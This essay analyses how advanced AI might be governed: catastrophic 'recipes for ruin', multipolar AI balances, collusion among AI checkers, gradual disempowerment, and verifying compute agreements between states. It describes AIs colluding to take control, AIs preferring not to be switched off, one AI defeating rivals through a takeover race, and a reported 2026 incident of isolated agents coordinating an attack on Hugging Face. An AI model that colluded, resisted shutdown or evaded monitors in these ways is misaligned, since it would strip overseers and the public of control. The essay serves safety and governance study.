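Spreading AI widely could also spread the means of destruction. Nielsen, who is sympathetic to d/acc, considers the possibility of a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of humanity. In his notes on Buterin, he argues that the only way to govern such a technology would be to remain ignorant of it. Defensive technology would be a good start, but it would not stop people from discovering the recipe.

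Nobody knows of one yet. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses some candidates. One is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognize them and that they would spread unchecked through the living world. Another is a simple nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed one was possible, though any builder would still need the nuclear material.

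AI could make such discoveries sooner and help people without expertise to use them. Nielsen argues that aligning the AI would not be enough, because others could build or modify systems without the same restrictions. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. This counts against Buterin's hope that wide access to AI will mainly strengthen defenders.

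Defenders of openness reply that society has usually dealt with dangers as they arose, and will have AI to help it do so again. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response and expects it to work well in the short term. But it depends on smaller accidents giving warning before the fatal one, and on institutions adapting as fast as the technology changes. He also notes that markets supply too little protection. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, so companies have less reason to prepare for the next pandemic than society does.

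Supporters can also argue that good protection might make a recipe harmless. A virus that would devastate today's cities might die out if buildings had clean air, and people can install air filters before they know which virus is coming. But some recipes may have no affordable countermeasure.

Nielsen's own remedy is also hard to achieve. Keeping everyone ignorant forever would require control over research everywhere, which is close to the central power Buterin fears. Nielsen admits he has no complete solution, and he doesn't ask for such control. He supports d/acc and other work that builds defensive capacity outside the AI companies.

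Mirror life research offers one encouraging precedent for restraint without a ruler. Many of the scientists who had been working towards creating it published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. But they were a small group of specialists, and AI that gave other people the expertise they lack would greatly increase the number who had to make the same choice.

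## The case for many AI systems that check one another

Buterin's plan requires at least one developer to have an AI it can trust. Other writers think people could be fairly safe even if most advanced AI systems were untrustworthy, as long as there were many of them and none could overpower the rest.

### One in ten

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this view with a thought experiment in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of getting an aligned ruler. If a large number survive instead, about 10% of them will be aligned, so humanity will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. People might then keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states often do through alliances.

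Whether that makes people safer depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect them. Suppose there are 100 superintelligences, and each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If five aligned ones are enough, humanity is safe about 98% of the time. If it takes 20, humanity is safe only 0.2% of the time, compared with 10% under a single ruler. In a large population, the aligned share will usually be close to 10%, so people are almost always safe if that share is more than enough and almost never safe if it is far too small. If any one misaligned system could kill everyone, all 100 would have to be aligned. In this thought experiment, many AIs are therefore safer than one only if defence is strong enough for a minority to protect people from the majority.

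Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worry that long wars between AIs could kill human bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, a one-off gamble on a single ruler might be safer. They tentatively conclude that humanity should still prefer several AIs to one.

### When one AI defeats the rest

Several AIs might not survive long enough to hold one another back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this problem for AIs that plan strategically and seek power. The first such AI would have a reason to disable its rivals before they could interfere with its plans, and the others would have a reason to prepare a defence. The model has four durations:

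- **Takeoff time:** how long a new AI takes to start acting on its own and become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time:** how long after the start of the first AI's takeoff the second AI's takeoff begins.
- **Attack time:** how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time:** how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

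Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The second AI's defence comes after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. The first AI therefore prevails if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

The model assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both AIs, so it cancels out, leaving

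attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose one AI's attack takes 30 days and a second AI's defence takes 20. If the second AI starts 5 days behind, it finishes on day 25 and survives, but if it starts 15 days behind, it doesn't finish until day 35 and loses. If the defence took as long as the attack, any delay would make the defender lose.

Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the possible orderings. In their example, someone is confident that the lag will last months and that attack and defence will each take days, and thinks defence will probably be about twice as fast as attack.

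| Durations, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | One AI prevails |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | One AI prevails |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | One AI prevails |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | One AI prevails |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Could go either way |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Could go either way |

The first AI always prevails if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. This happens in four of the six cases, which add up to 92%. In the other two, the first AI still prevails if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack, so 92% is a minimum.

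Nearly all of that 92% comes from the belief that the second AI will be months behind. Suppose instead that the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 days and a defence 3 days, all normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days. The chance of a single winner then falls to about 0.3%.

Scher and colleagues estimate a six-month lag between the United States and China. With that lag, the second AI could survive only if an attack took more than six months. A cyberattack that wiped a rival's computers might take days. But if Tom Davidson is right that a takeover would require years of physical construction, several AIs would have time to defend themselves.

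### What the model leaves out

The simple model has only two AIs, and each knows which of them is ahead. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the other defends as soon as it can. Neither knows what the other has chosen. An attack always succeeds against an AI with no defence and always fails against one with a completed defence. There is only one round, and the two AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

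Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of these assumptions. An AI that weighs consequences won't necessarily attack just because it is ahead. If it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. But if a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. They therefore suggest ensuring that a failed attack leaves the attacker worse off, for instance through trade that the victim could cut off. Developers could also give AIs goals that total control would do little to advance.

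An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend, because a rival may attack first. More rivals also make a complete victory less likely. If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of defeating each rival, its chance of defeating all ten of them is about 35%. But more AI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AI, or to catch and disable it in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that more projects may not make people safer overall.

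They are more confident about limiting the AIs' resources. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, and defence takes 50 days plus a lag of 51. The attacker wins by one day. If a shortage of computing power makes attack and defence each take 50% longer but leaves the lag unchanged, the attacker needs 150 days and the defender only 126. A cap on compute could therefore help preserve a balance of power, if it also applied to the leader.

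The assumption about bargaining matters most. Fighting wastes resources, so two AIs could usually both do better by agreeing to split whatever they would have fought over. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight anyway if they have reasons to hide their strength or can't trust each other to keep a deal. They think both problems would arise between AIs. A weaker AI that gave up resources for peace would strengthen its rival, which could still attack later.

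This is plausible for AIs that know little about one another. If they could inspect one another's code and confirm that promises would be binding, they might reach a stable agreement, and several could survive even with a long lag. But AIs that could make reliable deals with one another could also make deals at humanity's expense, so people would need them to cooperate well enough to avoid war but not well enough to conspire.

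### Why a single winner may be unlikely

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks a world of many AIs is likely (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, December 2025). An AI could get far ahead of the others by repeatedly improving itself only if each improvement made the next one at least as easy. Millidge doubts this would happen, because most activities bring diminishing returns. He points to plankton species, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without any one species replacing all the others. A very successful species creates opportunities for others that specialize in exploiting its weaknesses.

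Humans are an awkward exception to the comparison with plankton. They came to dominate the other large animals because human technology improved much faster than those animals could evolve defences. AI systems might differ as much in how fast they improve, and the dispute is about whether they do.

Millidge's point about coalitions is more convincing. He says there is "a big gap" between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody. Suppose one AI has 40% of the world's power and three rivals have 20% each. The leader can defeat any one of them, but not all three together. How long that lasts depends on how fast each side grows. If the leader's power doubles every six months and theirs doubles every year, the leader overtakes the whole coalition after about seven months. The rivals have to recognize the threat, agree to act and win within that time.

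Having many AIs would also let developers learn from mistakes, whereas under a single ruler the first serious mistake might be permanent. Millidge thinks developers could experiment with different kinds of alignment, as long as the values they gave their systems overlapped in ways that were good for people. If no system could seize control, a developer could study one that went wrong and do better with the next. Researchers have learned most of what they know about aligning language models by working with earlier, weaker ones.

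But repeated attempts help only if people survive the failures, and Scher and colleagues think people might not survive a failure in the most capable systems. Millidge would have to reply that other AIs could contain a system that failed. He expects a world full of aligned AIs to act together against any misaligned one, which assumes that developers have already aligned most AIs fairly well.

### Whether the AIs would collude

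Having many AIs might be no safer than having one if the AIs conspired. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers could make such collusion very difficult, and he returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

Drexler wants to organize AI more like a company than like a single mind. Several models would propose competing plans and criticize one another's. People would choose a plan, with advice from other models. Specialized agents would then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitored the work and reported to people. Each part might be superhuman at its task without needing broad goals of its own.

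Drexler thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do. It is easier still if a plot can succeed without everyone's help. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, limiting the channels between them, giving each only the information it needs, and making it possible for a single honest critic to expose a plot. If 20 critics each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a false answer, the chance that none does is about 1%.

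Developers would have commercial reasons to adopt most of these measures, since competing proposals and tough critics improve the answers.

Sceptics reply that 20 systems much smarter than their designers might all see that they would do better by cooperating. If they could predict one another's decisions well enough, they might not even need to exchange messages. Different goals wouldn't necessarily prevent this. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to make staplers might each prefer getting half the world's resources to being switched off, so they could agree to take control from people and split the resources. Only exactly opposed goals would rule out every such bargain, and nobody knows how to build superintelligent systems with exactly opposed goals.

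Developers could also reward models that report plots. If they kept the model that exposed a plot in use and shut down the plotters, each model would have a reason to report first. This would work only if the models cared about staying in use and people could tell true reports from false ones.

Drexler argues only that people can build some groups of AIs that resist collusion, which is enough to answer anyone who says collusion is inevitable. But his method assumes a designer who controls what each system knows and whom it can contact. A laboratory could do that for its own models, at least at first, but nobody could do it for all the AI systems of rival states, which would probably negotiate with one another repeatedly.

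His method would also work under a world government, which could use many competing AIs to check its plans. It therefore supports having many AI systems, and only indirectly supports having many independent powers.

It can be hard to keep AI systems apart. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

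The incident counts against relying on large numbers of agents or planned isolation alone. But one company ran all the agents on its own models, and they worked on similar tasks, so they lacked the diversity and opposing roles that Drexler considers important. The incident shows that similar AI agents can coordinate on a large scale, but not whether a rival developer's AI, with a reason to expose the plot, would have joined in or raised the alarm.

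### When the checkers share a flaw

AI systems can fail together without colluding. Suppose three models each miss 10% of a fourth model's deceptions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same deception only 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of deceptions exploit a weakness that all three share, at least 5% will get through, and adding more copies of these models won't catch them.

Copies of a model are especially likely to share weaknesses, because they have the same training and internal structure. Different models can share them too if their developers use similar data and methods. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, the second copy may miss the first one's mistakes. An attacker that finds a flaw in one copy can also use it against all the others, so having many copies may not make the system harder to disable.

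Shared flaws also change the thought experiment about 100 superintelligences. Suppose their developers all use one alignment method, which has a 10% chance of working. If it works, all 100 are aligned, and if it fails, none are. So humanity has the same 10% chance as it would under a single ruler, however many AIs there are.

If five aligned AIs were enough, diversity would raise the chance of having at least that many to 98%. If it took 20, diversity would cut the chance from 10% to 0.2%. Diverse AIs are therefore better when a minority of aligned ones can protect people, and a single well-tested method is better when almost all of them have to be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein notice part of this trade-off, as they expect diversity to make it harder for one AI to defeat all its rivals, but also harder for developers to align different systems by the same method.

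Developers could seek diversity where checking matters most. A government might require one company's model to review the work of a model that another company trained on different data. The government would learn more by measuring how often the two models make the same mistakes than by counting how many models it has.

### How competition could push people aside

People could lose control even if no AI colluded, rebelled or went to war. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies have usually had to take some account of ordinary people's interests because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, an organization that keeps relying on people will fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace a worker or remove a human supervisor might be sensible for the organization making it, but together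 these decisions could leave people with very little power.

People could even grow richer while this happened. Suppose people's incomes and the income that AI-run organizations keep for themselves start out equal, but people's incomes grow by 2% a year and the organizations' income by 10%. After 50 years, people's incomes would be about 2.7 times as high, but their share of the total would have fallen from half to about 2%. People would live comfortably, but the organizations would no longer need them. If those organizations wanted the land or energy that people used, people might have no way to refuse.

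Neither checks between AI systems nor aligning each AI with its owner would prevent this, because the systems might all be doing what their owners asked. An owner who told an AI to put people's welfare ahead of growth would be outcompeted by one who didn't. Bostrom's argument about competitive selection raises the same worry, and he thought the remedy might require a singleton.

Millidge is more hopeful about competition. He argues that it produced human kindness, because people who cooperated did better than people who fought alone. Affection helps friends survive hard times, and anger at cheats helps keep groups together. AI systems that traded repeatedly, remembered how others had behaved and had roughly equal power might develop similar habits. They could cooperate better than we do, since they might be able to read one another's internal states, which would make lying harder.

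But AIs could be kind to one another and still ignore people. One reader of Millidge's talk compared this to a world of corporations without people. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but the reader would see no value in that world. Millidge himself says that cooperation depends on roughly equal power, and people who could neither help nor harm the AIs much would have little to bargain with.

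He accepts that he has no good answer yet, but suggests aligning as many AIs as possible and connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in the AIs' society. Aligning many AIs would help if together they had enough power to protect people from the rest. Connecting brains to computers might keep some people useful for longer, but they would still be competing with systems that developers could copy and speed up at will.

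A more direct solution would be to limit the competition. The leading powers could agree to reserve certain decisions for people, or to guarantee everyone a share of the wealth that AI produces. These limits would have to bind every major competitor. A single authority could impose them by law, but several powers could maintain them only if each had a good enough reason to comply and could tell whether the others were complying.

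Competition might not keep the AIs separate forever. Large empires have been hard to run partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes they collect. An AI could avoid these problems by sending copies of itself, and two AIs might merge their goals instead of trading. Millidge thinks such mergers might eventually produce a singleton, and that this would be irreversible. He expects its values to reflect a compromise among the minds that joined it, because none would join without getting something it wanted. People would have a say in that compromise only if they, or AIs loyal to them, still had enough power when it was made.

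## The case for mutual verification between states

Rival powers might agree to limit dangerous AI, but each would keep to the limits only if it could tell whether the others were doing the same. Under mutual verification, states check one another's compliance without a higher authority. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed such a plan, called Plan A. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, each country would regulate its own companies and be able to verify what the others were doing.

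Arms control offers a precedent for mutual verification. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched a factory in Utah. But computations are harder to inspect than missiles. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running a model for customers, and inspectors who went inside might learn commercial or military secrets.

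In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues call this conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They still think states could verify many agreements if the inspected state helped prove its compliance. Most of their proposals focus on chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

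### What states would check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized AI development and unauthorized data centres. A state could use some of them without anyone's permission. Others would require the inspected state to admit inspectors, and the rest would require agreements about the hardware.

States could keep a register of AI chips, starting at the factory. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count the chips already in data centres and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could start almost immediately if governments let them in.

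The count would have to be very accurate. Supporters of Plan A say that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare. If the world had a million H100 chips and 1% were missing from the register, those 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in just over a day at full speed.

Chips could also report their location by answering signals from several servers. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, though, and today's chips don't protect such keys well enough against a determined state.

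Satellite images and energy use can reveal large data centres without the host state's help. A site with 100,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt needs 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, while a site with 100 chips needs no more than a large shop. Since developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

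A data centre could log what its chips did, and inspectors could rerun part of the work to check the log. They would then work out whether the unverified hours were enough for a forbidden training run. For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. Inspectors who had verified more than 440,000 chip-hours, or 61% of the total, could rule out a run of that size at that site during that month.

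States could also limit how much data passes between groups of chips, because training usually requires far more of this traffic than answering questions in text does. Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which is based on about a week of work, concludes that current prototypes for checking that chips only run finished models would probably be ineffective.

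A state might also want to know that a rival was using only models that had passed agreed safety tests. Network taps could record a data centre's traffic, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work to check which model had produced it. These checks would show that the model was the one tested, but not that the tests were adequate. MIRI warns that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

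In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives three examples of claims a state might want to prove: that certain chips are only running models, not training them; that a particular approved model is in use; and that training follows an agreed plan. Some tools can check only one such claim, so the firm wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most.

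### Five imperfect checks

Harack and colleagues recommend combining several verification methods, because none is perfect. Suppose satellites, chip registers, inspections, network taps and whistleblowers each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

A violation is more likely to escape every verification method if the methods' failures are linked, as with AI systems that share a weakness. Suppose each of five methods still misses half of all violations, but one violation in ten escapes all five for the same reason, perhaps because they all rely on the same false list of data centres. If the methods are otherwise independent, about 12% of violations escape all five.

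Whistleblowers are worth including in verification because they might know about a secret project that no device had recorded. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective for many kinds of claims. A government can frighten its own scientists into silence, but to keep a project hidden it would have to do this to everyone who knew about it.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the five checks raised a false alarm in 2% of years, states would face at least one in about 10% of years. They would need an agreed way to tell an error from a violation before anyone acted on an alarm.

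Even checks that miss only 3% of violations would not make the world safe for good. Suppose some state attempts a catastrophic violation once every 20 years on average, and succeeds whenever the checks miss it. The risk of catastrophe is then about 0.16% a year, or 14% over a century. Lasting safety would require the checks to keep improving or attempts to become rarer.

States might try to cheat less often if they expected to be caught. According to the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. With a 50% chance of detection, the loss must be more than twice the gain, but with a 97% chance it need only be slightly larger than the gain. The actual loss depends on how other states respond to cheating.

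### Checking a rival without trusting its chips

Rerunning a rival's work requires a computer with access to the rival's secrets. Whoever built that computer might have hidden something in it, and researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip during manufacture without adding circuits. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

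Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, therefore wants each side to use computers that it trusts, even if the other side doesn't. Both sides would have to trust only parts that are simple enough to inspect, such as optical splitters, which use joined strands of glass to copy a beam of light. If either side had doubts about a splitter, it could take it to a laboratory for testing.

Suppose China is checking an American data centre. The Americans would be checking Chinese ones in the same way. The process has five steps:

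1. **Recording.** Chinese network taps copy all traffic between a group of American AI servers and the outside world. They turn it into hashes, short fingerprints that would change if anyone altered the data but don't reveal what it contains. Only the hashes go to China. The Americans keep the original data, or the means to reproduce it, along with a description of what the servers were doing.
2. **Watching the taps.** A splitter gives the Americans a copy of everything the taps send out. They calculate the same hashes themselves to confirm that the taps are sending nothing else. American equipment then receives the signal and sends it on afresh, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the Chinese taps confirm that the Americans have not changed the hashes.
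3. **Choosing a sample.** China picks some hashes at random, perhaps months later. The Americans must supply the original data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre, along with whatever is needed to repeat the work.
4. **Recomputing.** The sealed area has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the United States, one by China and one by a third party. Each confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the work, and checks whether the agreement allowed it.
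5. **Releasing the result.** The computers compare their results. If they agree, a very short verdict leaves the area, and both countries see exactly what it says.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps would be too simple to reprogram. The sealed computers have to be more complicated because they must rerun AI models and run whatever screening software the two countries agree on. Guards and sensors would therefore monitor them closely.

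A simple computer that its owner can trust would be far too slow to rerun a large model. Cankaya proposes letting it use a fast but untrusted AI chip. The trusted computer gives the chip the input but not the answer the Americans recorded, so a sabotaged chip couldn't simply copy that answer. The trusted computer then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

Computers can also get slightly different answers when nobody is cheating, because they round numbers and may add them in a different order. A computer that keeps three digits will calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. The Americans would therefore have to record which hardware and software they used, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya argues that with this information another computer could reproduce the result exactly. *Verifying AI Compute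 by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a method that tolerates imperfect reproduction. The better a permitted computation predicts the data centre's output, the less room that output has for the results of hidden work.

A failed check would not always mean that the Americans had cheated. If they could not produce data matching a hash, they would fail outright. If the rerun gave a different answer, the cause might be a lie about the work or a technical fault. If the sealed computers disagreed, no verdict would leave the area, and both sides would have to investigate. China could leak one bit of secret information by causing such a disagreement on purpose, so the two countries would also have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

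### How much a sample can prove

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will expose the cheating about 95% of the time. If all *n* checks are clean, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*n* of the records are false. So 3,000 clean checks give them the same confidence that less than about 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is.

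However, a small share of a very large data centre can still be dangerous. In one with 200,000 H100s, 0.1% is 200 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two months. But cheaters would have to stay hidden the whole time. If 0.1% of the records were false every day and inspectors checked only 300 a day, they would have a 74% chance of missing the cheating on any given day. The chance of missing it 58 days in a row would be about 3 in 100 million.

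Random sampling is therefore a strong part of the design. The result assumes that hidden work leaves a false record and that anyone who checks the record will notice it is false. The weaker parts are ensuring that the taps capture all the traffic, that no secret data centres exist, and that the screening software detects forbidden work. Software can easily compare a model with an approved list, but deciding whether an answer helps someone make a weapon takes judgement.

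Training is also harder to check than the use of a finished model. Each answer to a customer is a small, separate piece of work, but in training many chips keep exchanging results, sometimes for long stretches before anyone saves a copy of the model. Inspectors might need a large part of the data centre to check one such stretch.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the sealed computers. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the private data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one proof took about 13 minutes on a single A100, an older AI chip. Cankaya calculates from this that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out cheating above 0.03%. For a model 100 times larger, each proof might take ten times as much computing.

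Many AI chips already have protected areas called trusted execution environments, which are much faster. But as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out, users have to trust the company that made the chip. Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a chipmaker from the other country.

### Limits on compute wear away

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *L* operations to train today will take *L*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. At the threefold annual rate cited in MIRI's draft agreement, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. At a sixfold rate, it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰.

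An agreement meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its limit at the same rate. Inspectors would then have a much harder job, even for the same data centre with 1,000 chips.

| | Limit, in operations | H100 hours needed to reach it | Share of the month's chip-hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁴ | 280,000 | 61% |
| After five years at threefold | 4 × 10²¹ | 1,100 | 99.8% |
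| After five years at sixfold | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 36 | 99.995% |

At the sixfold rate, one H100 could do the forbidden training in a day and a half, and a chip a tenth as fast could do it in about two weeks. MIRI says most ordinary processors and graphics cards are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will eventually have to adjust what counts as AI compute. If efficiency kept improving, the limits might come to cover home computers.

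States could then no longer verify the agreement by monitoring one another's data centres. Each would have to police its own population, and the others would have to check how well it did so, which is close to what Bostrom thinks the world would need if mass destruction became easy. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve rapidly and intend their methods to work anyway. Their methods might still show that a data centre was following the rules, but that would do little to reassure other states if the danger lay elsewhere.

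Efficiency may not keep improving this fast. After ten years at the sixfold rate, a job that now takes 200 H100s two months would take a single H100 less than 20 seconds, which is hard to believe. Governments could also slow the improvement by restricting research, as MIRI's draft would. But research on better training methods would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a large data centre, since much of it needs only a few people and modest computers.

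Supporters of Plan A also argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the large, visible projects. The visible projects' lead would help if they could use it to protect everyone else. It would help less during a long halt, because the secret project would catch up while the projects that obeyed the rules stood still. It would not help at all if the secret project could cause a catastrophe without being the most advanced.

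Mutual verification may therefore protect the world for a limited time. At the threefold rate, after about five and a half years an H100 could do in a month what takes 10²⁴ operations today. At the sixfold rate, it could do so after a little over three years. States would have to use the time to solve alignment, build defences, or find a way to govern AI that runs on ordinary computers.

### Readiness and cost

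The sources disagree about how soon verification could be ready, partly because they have different agreements in mind. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool their AI resources. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, because weapons are mobile and armies guard them closely.

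The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is fairly optimistic that states could verify simpler facts now or soon, such as how much compute a developer has, where that compute is, and whether the developer followed agreed safety procedures.

Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but that many agreements could probably still work if states needed them very soon. Inspectors could make up for missing technology if governments gave them enough access. This is plausible for counting chips, which people can do by hand, but less so for secret military work, since the inspected state would have the most to lose by letting inspectors in.

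Both reports also rely partly on data centres that rivals could jointly verify or trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya's design would avoid the need for chips that both sides trust, but nobody has built the whole system. Engineers have not yet made one of its main devices, which would use circuits that nobody can reprogram to remove hidden messages from network traffic. They also need to work out how to install the equipment securely, shield whole data centres cheaply, and keep the sealed computers from leaking secrets.

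Amodo has graded the 17 engineering projects this approach needs. Most had either not started or were not on track, according to the developers of *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap. A reader who commented on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, suggested starting with simpler, coarse monitoring of what chips are doing. This could provide an early warning without proving exactly what each chip had computed. It might be ready sooner, but would probably leave more room for dispute about what a warning meant.

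Money looks like a smaller obstacle than time. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's links to the outside would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre, and taps on the much heavier traffic inside about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the outside links and $20 million to $150 million for the inside ones. These estimates leave out other parts of the system, such as the guards and the sealed computers. Cankaya thinks the whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

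Supporters of Plan A expect verification to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre, after an initial expense of several billion dollars. Engineers have not yet tested the equipment at full scale, but even if it cost several times as much, the expense would be small compared with what companies spend on AI. States would have to start the engineering before they sign an agreement if they want to rely on verification from the first day. The IFP, an American think tank, has urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

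## Can agreements hold without an enforcer above the parties?

Inspectors can discover that a state is cheating, but they can't make it stop. A world government could send police or troops. Without one, the only penalties are those the other parties choose to impose, and a state considering cheating has to guess what they will do.

### Repeated dealings and final prizes

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can punish cheating by no longer cooperating. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described computer tournaments in which programs met repeatedly and chose each time whether to cooperate or cheat, with no enforcer above them. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied its partner's previous move.

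Suppose two states have agreed to limit their AI development, and each gains 60 from every year in which both comply. A state that cheats gets 100 in the first year. Then its rival starts cheating too, and the resulting race is worth only 20 a year to each. If both states value next year at 90% of this one, complying forever is worth 600, while cheating is worth 280. A state would gain by cheating only if it valued next year less than half as much as this one.

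Now suppose the first state to build superintelligence might become dominant, and would then get 100 every year without ever facing retaliation. Winning would be worth 1,000, and a failed attempt would still be worth 280. Cheating is then the better choice whenever the chance of winning is above 44%. If dominance were worth 500 a year, a chance above 7% would be enough.

In the ordinary game, cheating becomes less attractive the more the states care about the future. Patience helps much less when cheating could win permanent dominance, because a patient state also values that dominance more. In the example where dominance is worth 100 a year, a state never needs more than a 50% chance of winning to make cheating worthwhile, however patient the states are.

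Cooperation can also break down if both sides know when their dealings will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so each side has a reason to cheat then, and therefore also in the round before. Two governments that expected superintelligence to settle their rivalry within a few years would be in a similar position.

### How likely detection has to be

In a single decision, a state might get 60 from complying, 100 from cheating undetected and 0 from being caught. If its chance of being caught is *d*, cheating is worth 100(1 − *d*) on average, so *d* must reach 40% before cheating is no better than complying. With a milder penalty that leaves a caught state with 50, cheating is worth 100 − 50*d*, and *d* must reach 80%. Both figures follow from Aumann and Lindell's rule, because a state gains 40 by cheating undetected, and being caught lowers its payoff by 100 in the first case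 and 50 in the second.

Better inspection can therefore make up for weak penalties, but only to a point. If being caught were worth more than 60 to the state, even certain detection would not deter it.

Detection also helps only if the other states still have time to respond, so its value depends on breakout time, the time a secret project needs to gain an irreversible advantage. Suppose breakout takes 12 months, inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering the project, and the other states need two months to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors must then discover the project in the first 10 months, and the chance that they do is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

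| Breakout time | Chance of detection in time | Enough if being caught yields 0? | Enough if being caught yields 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months | 65% | Yes | No |
| 6 months | 34% | No | No |
| 2 months | 0% | No | No |

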